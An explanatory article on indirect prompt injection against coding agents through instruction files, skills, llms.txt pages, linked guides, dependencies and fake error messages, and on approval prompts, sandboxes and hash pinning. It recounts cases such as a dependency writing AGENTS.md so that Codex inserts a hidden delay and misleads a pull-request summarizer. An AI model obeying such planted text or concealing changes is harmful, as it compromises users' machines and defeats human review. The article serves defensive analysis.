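# Prompt injection through documents that AI agents are told to follow, and the security of approval prompts

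## How agents read instructions and ask for permission

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a file editor or a browser. Programmers use agents to write, test and install software, and they often give an agent a document to follow, such as a README, a setup page or a file of project rules. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting text where the model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Since an agent can delete files or send them to a stranger, many agents stop before a risky action and show an approval prompt, a dialog where the user can allow or refuse it. A weakness of this protection is that the reason for the action may be in a page the user has never opened.

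### The agent loop

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime or harness, builds its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The runtime assembles a prompt from the user's request and other text. The prompt is converted into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates new tokens, which are converted back into text. This text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the runtime carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of calls before then. Each new prompt begins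 with the whole previous one, so a page the agent read in its third step is still part of the input at the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the runtime has replaced it with a shorter version.

In Codex, every item in the initial prompt has a role. The roles, from most weight to least, are system, developer, user and assistant. A developer message describes the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, and when the agent should ask for permission. Standing instructions, which the runtime collects from several sources, come next, followed by a note on the working folder and then the user's typed request. The standing instructions and the typed request both have the role "user". A README usually arrives later and by a different route. In Bolin's example, the model requests a shell command that displays the file, and the text comes back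 as tool output.

The model receives all of this, including the labels, as one sequence. Training can teach a model to give the labels weight, but they don't guarantee that it will. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, describe the user's request and the attacker's text as "the same kind of tokens".

The runtime can refuse to run a tool call whatever the model has concluded. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software enforces permission settings regardless of what the model decides, while instruction files only shape the model's behavior, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. But enforcement may not cover every tool. The Codex sandbox that Bolin describes applies to the shell tool that comes with Codex, and tools from outside servers have to supply their own limits.

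### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. Indirect prompt injection occurs when a third party places text in content an agent reads and the agent treats that text as an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that earlier work had assumed a malicious user who prompts the model directly, for example to make an application drop its original task or reveal its hidden instructions.

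Greshake and colleagues classified the ways such text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a public web page or in a code repository and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads their mail. Users can also introduce it themselves by copying text from a website into a chat. In a multi-stage attack, a short injection makes the model fetch a longer one from another source. Their tests included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them. They compared processing untrusted text with such a system to executing arbitrary code.

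That comparison has since become more literal, because an agent that installs software has a terminal, the user's files and a network connection, whereas Bing Chat could search and answer. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this greater privilege as one of the differences between attacks through project documentation and the web attacks of 2023.

Approval prompts can help only against indirect injection, where the user is the victim and has every reason to refuse if the dialog gives any sign that something is wrong. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker and would approve the action himself.

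### The documents that agents follow

An instruction document is a file or page written to direct work. The oldest common kind is the README, which introduces a software project. Developers write READMEs for other people, and agents read them when they have a reason to.

AGENTS.md is a plain text file in the project folder that serves as a README for agents, with setup commands, test commands and project rules. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it, according to the format's own site. A large project can hold many such files, and the one closest to the file being edited takes precedence. The user's typed requests override all of them. If an AGENTS.md file lists test commands, the agent will try to run them without being asked.

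Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. When a session starts, the runtime looks for the file in the working folder and every folder above it, and combines all the files it finds into the model's input. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), which examined 100 such files from popular projects, describes most runtimes as following the same pattern, adding the text to the prompt when the session starts and keeping it there. The user does not have to mention the file or know that it exists.

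A skill is a folder containing instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a presentation, in a file named SKILL.md. It may also contain scripts and reference material. According to the format's site, Agent Skills, an agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, it sees only the skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, it reads the full instructions. While following them, it may open other files or run the bundled code. Anthropic developed the format and, in December 2025, made it an open standard (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*).

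Online guides can change more easily than the other kinds because they sit on a web server, not in the project folder. Many are now written for machines as well as people. The text version of Anthropic's page on CLAUDE.md, for example, opens with an instruction to fetch an index of the documentation from a second address before going further. The instruction is harmless and useful, but it means that an agent sent to read one page is also told to open a second one.

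An instruction chain is a series of documents in which each one directs the agent to the next. Runtimes build some chains automatically. For example, a CLAUDE.md file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep. The first time a project imports files from outside the project, Claude Code shows the user a dialog that lists them. Other chains depend on the model choosing to follow a link, which it does not always do. According to a practitioner's guide quoted by dos Santos and colleagues, Claude will often ignore the path of an external document unless the text explains why and when to read it.

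### Permission settings

Two separate controls govern an agent's tool calls. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls them the sandbox mode, which determines what a command can technically reach, and the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. Claude Code also separates the two. The names differ between products, but there are five common settings.

| Setting | Who or what decides | In Claude Code | In Codex |
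|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The user, action by action | Manual mode | The "untrusted" approval policy |
| Standing approval | The user, once, for later actions too | Allow rules, accept-edits mode | Trust in a working folder |
| Automated review | A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Sandbox for shell commands | Read-only or workspace-write mode |
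| No checks | Nobody | Bypass mode | Full access with approvals off |

Even when set to ask each time, Claude Code and Codex allow some read operations without approval. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but it reads files in the working folder freely. Under its "untrusted" policy, Codex runs commands without asking if it recognizes them as safe read operations.

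A standing approval can cover more than its name suggests. For example, accept-edits mode lets the agent edit files in the working folder without asking, and also run several common file commands there, including deletion.

In automated review the user sees few prompts or none. Claude Code first checks the user's own rules and allows reads and ordinary edits in the working folder, then sends the remaining actions to a separate model, the classifier. Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026) announced this auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, and later versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Codex still sends its approval requests to the user by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that if the user switches the reviewer on, a second agent answers requests to go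 beyond the sandbox's limits, while the sandbox and those limits stay the same.

A sandbox also reduces the number of approval prompts. In its usual setting, Codex can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, but those commands have no network access. It asks for approval only when it needs to go beyond these limits. Users can also turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, which suits unattended runs. By contrast, bypass mode in Claude Code removes both the safety checks and nearly all prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only inside an isolated machine.

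### An installation guide with a link to another site

Suppose a user asks an agent to set up a software project by following the project's installation guide. One step in the guide links to a page on another site. Someone else maintains that page, and the user has never seen it. The agent opens the page and carries out the instructions it finds there.

Kao and colleagues studied a closely related case. They gave agents real README files to install software from and planted an instruction either in the README or in a file up to five links away. They assumed an attacker who only changes static text and never accesses the victim's computer.

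The runtime could ask for approval at several moments, the earliest being before the agent has read anything. Depending on the setup, Codex starts in read-only mode until the user marks the working folder as trusted. The user then judges the project as a whole, without knowing where its guide will lead the agent.

Agents rarely need approval to read the guide, and there is a fair argument for leaving it that way. UT Austin recommends allowing reads inside a project because text can steer the agent, but only a tool that changes or discloses something can do damage. If users had to approve every read, they would also soon stop looking at the approval prompts, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

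When the agent opens the link, it leaves the material that the user chose. Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most network actions, while auto mode by default allows requests that only read a web page. Codex asks before it runs a command that needs the network, but its search tool can return a stored copy of a web page even when commands have no network access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter policy for the company's own staff, which requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Such a prompt would alert the user before the agent opened the second site, but it could show only the new address, not what the agent would read there.

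The next opportunity comes when the agent runs an installation step. Auto mode lets the agent install packages that the project's own files declare, and by default it blocks commands that download code and immediately execute it. Codex in its usual setting would ask for approval, because the download needs network access. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) records a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 read a project's README carefully and then executed the installation script it named, without opening the script first. An approval prompt at that moment would have shown the user a command to run a file with an innocent name, but not the file's contents, which the agent hadn't seen either.

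After that, approval prompts can still appear if a step writes outside the project folder or sends data elsewhere. UT Austin would never allow these actions to become routine, because restoring a backup can't undo a disclosure.

An agent can install the wrong package even if every step looks ordinary. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes project setup as a chain of delegations: the developer relies on the agent, the agent on the project's files, and the files on a package index, the online catalogue that supplies the software. The connection to the index may be authenticated, but no one in the chain checks the package's name, source and version against what the developer wanted. An approval prompt leaves that check to the user, who can do it only if they know which package the guide should have named.

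## Why agents obey the documents they are told to follow

When a user asks an agent for last night's basketball score, the agent needs only a fact from a web page, so it can ignore any instructions on the page and still answer. But if the user asks it to set up a project by following the installation guide, it needs the guide's instructions to do the task. Ignoring them would protect the agent from anything an attacker had planted in the guide, but the project would not get installed.

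Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, text returned by a tool has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information. But a user can delegate authority to a source, even implicitly. For example, when a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to act on the project's AGENTS and README files, even if the user hasn't mentioned them.

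### The Trusted Executor Dilemma

An agent can set up unfamiliar software only if it carries out instructions in the documentation. An attacker can write an instruction in the same style and on the same subject as the genuine ones, and an agent that cannot tell them apart has to carry out both or refuse both. Kao and colleagues, who planted instructions in real README files, call this problem the Trusted Executor Dilemma. They conclude that the weakness comes from the basic design of instruction-following agents, not from a bug, and that restricting an agent's trust in documentation would impair its main function.

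The claim about usefulness is hard to dispute. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who trained models to resist injected text, conceded it in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They wrote that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following instructions in less trusted inputs, but that this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions.

The claim that agents cannot tell the instructions apart is weaker. It may be true of the wording, since a request to upload a file can read the same whoever wrote it. But the agent also has the user's request as context, and it can often predict what a step would do. Installing a library usually involves downloading packages, but hardly ever sending the user's private files to a stranger. In Kao and colleagues' own tests, the agent followed planted instructions much less often when they involved sending an email than when they involved copying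 a file to a server. They interpret this as a blind spot for file operations, which is fair, but it also shows that the agent did not treat every step in a document alike. Their main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, so the results can't establish a permanent limit.

The argument is much stronger for steps that an honest guide might also contain, such as installing a package with an unfamiliar name or running a setup script. Whether such a step is safe may depend on who controls the package or what the script does, and the agent can't learn that from the guide alone.

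Kao and colleagues also propose ways to restrict trust without removing it. Agents could trust documentation from a downloaded project less than the user's own words, examine shell commands and outgoing transfers more closely, and show the user any sensitive action before taking it. An agent with these restrictions could still install software, so the dilemma doesn't rule out options between obeying everything and refusing everything, though it is a good argument against both extremes. One drawback is that an installation guide consists largely of shell commands, so a rule that singles them out would apply to most of the guide.

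### What "follow this guide" authorizes

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user who tells an assistant to follow a document does not thereby authorize every step in it. In one example, a user tells the assistant to follow the instructions on a company wiki page about new security procedures. An attacker has altered the page to add directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user's request, read literally, covers these steps, but OpenAI counts simply carrying them out as a violation. The assistant should describe the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them.

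Another reading is that the user has authorized only the steps needed for the goal. This would exclude turning off two-factor authentication, and it explains why the user's request gives the guide any authority. But people consult a guide because they don't know which steps are needed. The agent may not know either, and an attacker can write that a step is required. This reading would also exclude some harmless steps the user might want, such as installing an optional code formatter.

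A third possibility is to limit the authority to steps the user could have foreseen. Someone who could foresee every step would not need the guide, so this limit works better for kinds of effect than for individual steps. A person who asks for an installation expects new packages and changed files in the project folder, but not new administrators on the company's accounts. However, expectations vary with experience. A professional developer might expect an installer to change shell settings that a beginner may never have heard of.

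Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the assistant should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer. The source also matters. An AGENTS.md file in the working folder deserves more trust than a stray text file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

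This approach is more workable than any of the simple readings. The agent can take a step that serves the goal and has the kind of effect the user would expect, but it should ask the user before taking an unexpected or harmful one. The most dangerous cases therefore end in a request for confirmation, and the protection depends on how well the user answers. OpenAI recognizes part of this problem, warning that confirmations for trivial actions could lead to approval fatigue. According to the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's models also do not yet fully follow these rules.

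The user can also set the limits in advance. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer gives a customer service assistant a customer's written preferences and tells it to use them for style but not for substance. The preferences include a closing phrase and a demand for shipping discounts. When the customer asks for free shipping, the assistant should refuse and end its reply with that phrase. Similarly, a user could let an installation guide determine which packages to install but not which files leave the computer. A user who only asks the agent to follow the guide sets no such limit.

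### Training models to rank their sources

Developers have tried to make models themselves resistant to injected text. Wallace and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave an application developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full privileges. Their remedy, the instruction hierarchy, ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output.

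A lower-ranked instruction can be aligned or misaligned with those above it. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request to speak Spanish is aligned, and the model should comply. A message telling the chatbot that it is now a gardening helper is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer the whole request. For misaligned ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including some types it had not been trained on, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests. For browsing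 and tool use, they assumed for simplicity that every instruction the model found was misaligned. That assumption suits an agent looking up a basketball score, but it would prevent an agent from following an installation guide.

OpenAI's later training set ranks four sources of instructions: system, developer, user and tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines how to resolve conflicts between them. The procedure starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the sources from highest rank to lowest. At each source, B is the set of responses still allowed, and C is the set that satisfies that source's instructions. If B and C overlap, the allowed set becomes B ∩ C, the responses in both. If they don't overlap, the model ignores that source's instructions.

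If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model ignores the user's request. But if a user asks an agent to install a project according to a guide, and an attacker has added a line telling the agent to send a private file elsewhere, the agent can do both. The rule as written therefore allows the attacker's line, unless a higher-ranked instruction forbids sending files.

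The *Model Spec* closes this gap for ordinary web pages, because tool output has no authority by default and so the attacker's line doesn't count as an instruction. A user who says "Follow this guide" reopens the gap by giving the text some authority. The ranking determines which source wins a conflict, but not how much authority the user meant to pass on. Designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text have a similar problem, because in this case much of the plan is in the guide.

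The training worked on the problem it addressed. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini simple tasks with a high-priority instruction, while another model repeatedly searched for lower-priority messages that would make it fail. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents rose from 0.44 to 1.00. People who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%.

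These figures are weak evidence about guides, though, because the researchers used only tasks that a short program could grade objectively from the high-priority instruction alone, whatever the attacker wrote below it. Grading a response to "follow this guide" would require knowing which of the guide's steps the user had authorized, and the high-priority instruction doesn't contain that information.

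### How runtimes present instruction files

The runtime can give a document more authority before the model reads it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how Claude Code and Codex do this. Claude Code puts the contents of CLAUDE.md into a user message directly after the system prompt, introduced by a statement that they override any default behavior and that "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex puts AGENTS.md into the same kind of message, under a heading with the project's path and inside a tag that marks the contents as instructions, but without the emphatic introduction.

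In this message, both runtimes put the user-level file, which holds the user's rules for all projects, before the project's file, which a stranger may have written. A README or a piece of code arrives as tool output instead, so the same sentence can reach the model as an instruction or as information, depending on which file it is in.

Xu and Wu tested what happens when an instruction file is out of date. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and the working code consistently used another. For example, the file might tell the agent to report messages with Python's print function in a project that had moved to its logging system. The agent had to add a feature that required four or five choices between such conventions. For each pair of conventions, some projects' files prescribed one and some prescribed the other, so a model's own preference could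 not explain the result. Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol, and nobody was available to answer questions during a run.

The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. The two products behaved differently in other respects:

| Without the added sentence | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
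| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict and usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it listed the existing modules as violations of CLAUDE.md. Codex's rewrites were more damaging: they removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

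Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user-level file, instructing the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code whenever documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to the hierarchy, since the file arrives as an instruction and the code as lower-ranked tool output. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because they changed the rule about which source should take precedence and left the file in the same position. An agent might also follow the file because it assumes the team wants new code to use a different convention from the old. Delivering the same file as tool output would help separate these explanations.

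The most relevant result for security is that noticing a problem did not stop the agent from going ahead. But the conflicts were about coding style and similar conventions, so the rate at which agents followed the file does not show how often they would obey a harmful instruction. The added sentence would also do little against an attacker. It works because the agent can check an outdated description against the code, but an attacker who controls the project may have written the code too, and a guide that names a malicious package need not contradict anything in the folder.

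### How much agents rely on these files

Agents use instruction files heavily, often without a request from the user. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched for, read, edited or created documentation. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md accounted for 35.4% of these, and plans and other notes that agents keep for themselves made up another 25.1%. READMEs accounted for 6.5%. API references, a main concern of earlier research on documentation, accounted for 1.3%. The count excludes files that the runtime loads when a session starts, so it understates how often agents are exposed to instruction files.

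A user's instruction prompted only 20.4% of the interactions. In 70.2%, the agent turned to the document on its own initiative or because its current work required it. The argument that the user asked for the document's steps therefore applies directly to only a minority of cases. In the rest, any authority the document has must come from the kind of implicit delegation that OpenAI describes.

Gao and Chen found little sign that agents check what they read. Agents ran a test within three events of consulting a document 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work. They found no explicit case of an agent using a document to check code, although a model could do this in its reasoning, which the logs of tool calls don't include.

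The files are mostly about getting work done. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 public projects. In its content analysis, 75.9% of files covered testing and 70.8% gave details on writing the code, but only 14.8% mentioned security requirements. A typical CLAUDE.md had 485 words and scored as difficult to read. Developers changed the files often, usually with small additions.

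Other evidence suggests that many files are never maintained. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had not changed since their first version. This result may differ from that of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues because they chose public projects to which agents were already contributing. Even active projects can fall behind. Xu and Wu found that, for 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in Codex's own repository contained an instruction for agents to update a document that no longer existed.

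Agents also write these files. Nearly half of the interactions with instruction files in Gao and Chen's sessions were edits or new files. When an agent adds a line to AGENTS.md, the runtime presents that line as an instruction in later sessions, even if the agent took it from a web page. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that runtimes can also relabel text from a file as a user instruction when they pass work along. The role on a message therefore may not show where its contents came from.

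## Linked pages and instructions that change after review

Reading an installation guide before asking an agent to follow it protects the user only if the agent later acts on the same text and nothing else. Text the user never reviewed can enter the task in several ways, including through a dependency, a software package that the project needs to run.

| How the text arrives | What someone inspected | What came later | The assumption that failed |
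|---|---|---|---|
| A link to another page | The guide containing the link | The linked page, or a new owner of a name it mentions | A trustworthy guide leads only to trustworthy places |
| A remote guide the agent fetches on each run | The page on the first visit | Whatever the server returns next time | The same address keeps returning the same text |
| A file edited after review | An earlier version | An edit or an automatic update | The next version will be as safe as the last |
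| A dependency that writes an instruction file | The project's own files | A new or altered AGENTS.md | Only the project's developers write its instructions |
| An error message that suggests a next step | The guide and perhaps the code | A message that appears only when something fails | An error message comes from a trustworthy source |

### Links and remote guides

Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI agents a short summary of the site and links to its main pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) counted 584,107 of them. A plugin had produced two thirds of these files, which means many site owners may never have read their own.

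These files can be dangerous even when nobody has tampered with them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer variants, and 120 of these files pointed to a package or domain name that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. According to the records, Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes had carried out some of the installations.

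TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the risk to documentation that is outdated or invented by an AI model. The instructions were on the companies' own sites and looked normal, so reading the guides more carefully would not have revealed the problem. Someone would have had to check who owned each name at the moment of installation. The experiment does not show how often agents install such packages, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing.

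A link can also lead to a page written to mislead agents. In December 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported 531 domains hosting an identical page presented as a backup skill. According to Abbi Labs' *Breakdown*, the page contains a request for agents to copy a project's entire history to an outside server. It also includes sensible advice, such as never storing secrets in the project, which makes the request look responsible. Unit 42 does not know whether any agent complied.

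A user may have read a remote guide, but the page can change before the agent next fetches it. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, distributed a skill with an instruction to fetch a page from its site every four hours or more and follow it. Someone who read the whole skill would have seen that instruction but not the page's future contents. Willison warned that users were relying on the site's owner to stay honest and on the site to stay secure.

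An attacker might not need to control the site. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how researchers used only Moltbook's intended features to place a harmless request where agents would read it. More than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries responded in less than a week.

Site owners may not notice a change either. Webhosting.today's *The File Nobody Watches* (2026) reports that none of 110 hosting companies that published an llms.txt file had a control that would detect an edit. This may be overstated, since a company could monitor its files privately.

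### Files that change or appear on the user's computer

An update can replace a skill or project that a user has downloaded, and the user's earlier approval may still apply to the changed files. If an attacker takes over a trusted developer's account, everyone who accepts updates automatically may receive the attacker's version. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, therefore recommends monitoring a skill's behavior even after it is vetted, and moving it to a less trusted category if it makes unexpected tool calls.

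New files can also appear in a folder the user considers their own. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case that the company Forever Security reported in October 2026. The company found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder with an instruction to install a known malicious package. It stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code.

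The *Model Spec*'s distinction between stray downloads and project instructions can fail if the user starts an agent in the Downloads folder. That folder becomes the working folder, and the runtime may load a stranger's file as the project's instructions.

### NVIDIA's test of a malicious dependency

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a dependency can write the instruction file itself. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, created a malicious software library and a small program that used it. The team turned off Codex's internet access and asked it to change the program's greeting.

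When the library ran inside the Codex environment, it wrote its own AGENTS.md file. Codex followed this file instead of the user's request, leaving the greeting unchanged and inserting a five-minute delay into the program. The summary of the pull request (the proposal that other developers read before accepting a change) did not mention the delay, because Codex had added a code comment that misled the model writing the summary.

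NVIDIA reported the problem to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI asked how much more risk this posed than an ordinary malicious dependency, and whether developers would see the change in the diff, the list of altered lines. NVIDIA replied that manual review of diffs has limits and that attackers could use AI to adapt. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the existing risk and planned no changes.

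NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious library can already run code. In the test, the library was part of the finished program and could have caused a delay without the agent. However, in this attack the agent writes the harmful change into the project's own code, so removing the library later would not remove the delay. The change also arrives as part of work the developer requested, with a misleading description.

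Defenders have traditionally inspected the package itself, but according to the security company Tenable, recent attacks put the harmful content in the agent's configuration files instead. Deleting only the package would leave those files, and the instructions in them, in place.

NVIDIA recommends several mitigations:

- Use separate security agents to examine pull requests written by AI.
- Fix dependencies to exact versions and scan them for malicious packages.
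- Limit which configuration files an agent can read and write, and use security software to protect their integrity.
- Set alerts for unexpected file changes and suspicious code.
- Test models for prompt injection weaknesses and filter their inputs and outputs.

Protecting AGENTS.md from edits addresses the cause most directly, since a library rarely has a good reason to change it. The protection has to cover every program on the machine, because in this test the library wrote the file and the agent only read it. Pinning the library's version would not have helped, because the library was malicious from the start. A security agent might catch the delay, but it could be misled by the same code comment that misled the summarizer.

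### Error messages as instructions

Good error messages often include a suggested fix, such as installing a missing component, and agents use these suggestions to repair a failed setup. A user who has read the guide may never have seen the message, because it appears only when a program fails. The author of a malicious package can decide when the program fails and what fix to put in the message.

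An attacker can also fake a program's message. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent whose developers used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports. The attack began with a bug report whose title imitated a tool error, and it led to compromised releases of Cline. Anyone could submit a report, and the sorting agent had permission to run shell commands. The developers could have inspected their instructions to the agent and found nothing wrong, because the harmful text arrived later as data.

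### Why checking documents one at a time is not enough

Suppose the installation guide links to a page about setting up a database, and that page recommends a small helper package. The link, the installation step, and the package's description in the package index each look ordinary to a person who checks them. But if an agent follows the chain and has permission to install the package, the package's owner can run code on the user's computer.

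The "clean repository" demonstration in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) exploited this gap. Asking Claude Code to get a harmless-looking project running could give an attacker control of a shell under the developer's account. No file in the project contained the harmful command, which came from an outside source during setup.

eWEEK's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) notes that scanners, code reviewers and dependency audits had little to flag because the harmful content was not in the project. The attacker could also replace that content at any time without editing the project. Hall and Engelbrecht say the attack succeeded because its parts were split across systems that "are never examined together". Their proof of concept shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

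Criminals have used outside content in a similar way. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, describe a configuration file, apparently part of a coding challenge, that caused a code editor to download and run code from outside pages. Someone submitted the file to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, but it went undetected for several days. An analyst later confirmed that it was malicious. Google sells the AI tool that flagged the file, and a single success reported by the seller is weak evidence of how well the tool works in general. Google also recommends that organizations define which agent-facing files a project may contain and review them automatically before accepting changes. This policy would catch many bad files, but it would not cover changes made to an outside page after the review.

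*Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of these chains, analyzed 1.43 million public skills and traced which other skills, software packages and online services each one relied on. For six kinds of risky pattern, such as running code from a remote source or sending out credentials, between 60% and 78% of the affected skills had the pattern only through something they depended on, so someone who read only the skill itself would have missed it.

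Most of the patterns behind these figures came from automated text matching, and Jia and colleagues treat them as reasons to look closer, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. For skills that public reports had already named as malicious, only 26 of the 194 affected skills were connected to a malicious skill solely through a dependency. Checking the first document is therefore still worthwhile and would catch many of the known malicious cases.

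Checking the whole chain by hand is often impractical. One skill for designing Windows 95-style web pages declared no packages itself but relied on three other skills. Those skills led to others, bringing the total to 1,754 packages. Even if a reviewer read everything, the documents could change afterward.

Hall and Engelbrecht suggest that agents should show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script downloads. This would be much more informative than showing the command alone. But the runtime would have to fetch the downloaded content first, show it to the user and then run exactly that copy.

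### Pinning a document to a version or hash

Pinning means recording which version of a document someone reviewed and refusing to use any other. The simplest method is to name a version number. *SoK* recommends this for skills because always taking the latest release can let a compromised update spread automatically to every user. But a version number is only a label, so the protection depends on the service that supplies the file never allowing anyone to change the contents under an existing number.

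A content hash removes this reliance on the supplier. A hash function H turns a document of any length into a short value, and changing even one character almost certainly changes that value. When someone reviews a document d, the runtime stores h = H(d). Before each later use, it calculates H(d′) for the text d′ it is about to load, and continues only if H(d′) = h.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit values. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ brute-force attempts to replace an existing document with a different one that has the same hash. An author who prepared a harmless and a harmful version together would need only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, but that is still far more than any computer could make. If the hashes match, the runtime can therefore treat the text as identical to what the reviewer saw.

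The runtime would also have to store the hash somewhere that the project's code cannot change. In NVIDIA's test, the library could write to the project folder, so it could have replaced a hash kept there.

Pinning would stop edited files and altered remote guides, but it would also block useful updates. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes how developers revise skills after they fail. A user who stays on an old version keeps its faults. Pinning would defeat the purpose of a page like Moltbook's, which agents fetch repeatedly to get new instructions. Every small correction to an AGENTS.md file would change the hash and require another review, and developers edit these files so often that strict pinning could cause approval fatigue. Showing the user only the changed lines would reduce the work, although a short change can be as dangerous as a long one.

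A digital signature is less restrictive than a hash because it lets the runtime accept any new version that the original author has signed. But it gives no protection if the author becomes malicious or an attacker steals the signing key. A hash would still block the new version in both cases.

Pinning does not protect against text that was already harmful when the user pinned it. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found a skill file that told agents to send out credentials under the pretext of maintenance. It had been active for nearly two months without any detections, and its hash could have matched on every run. A pinned copy can also remain available after a service removes the original. Jia and colleagues found copies of publicly reported malicious skills in another project, where other skills could still depend on them.

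A guide's hash covers the address of a linked page but not the page's contents, so the page can change completely while the guide stays the same. For this reason, *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises users to inspect outside addresses as well as the skill's own files. To protect the whole chain, the guide would need to include a hash of each linked page, each of those pages would need to include hashes of the pages it links to, and so on.

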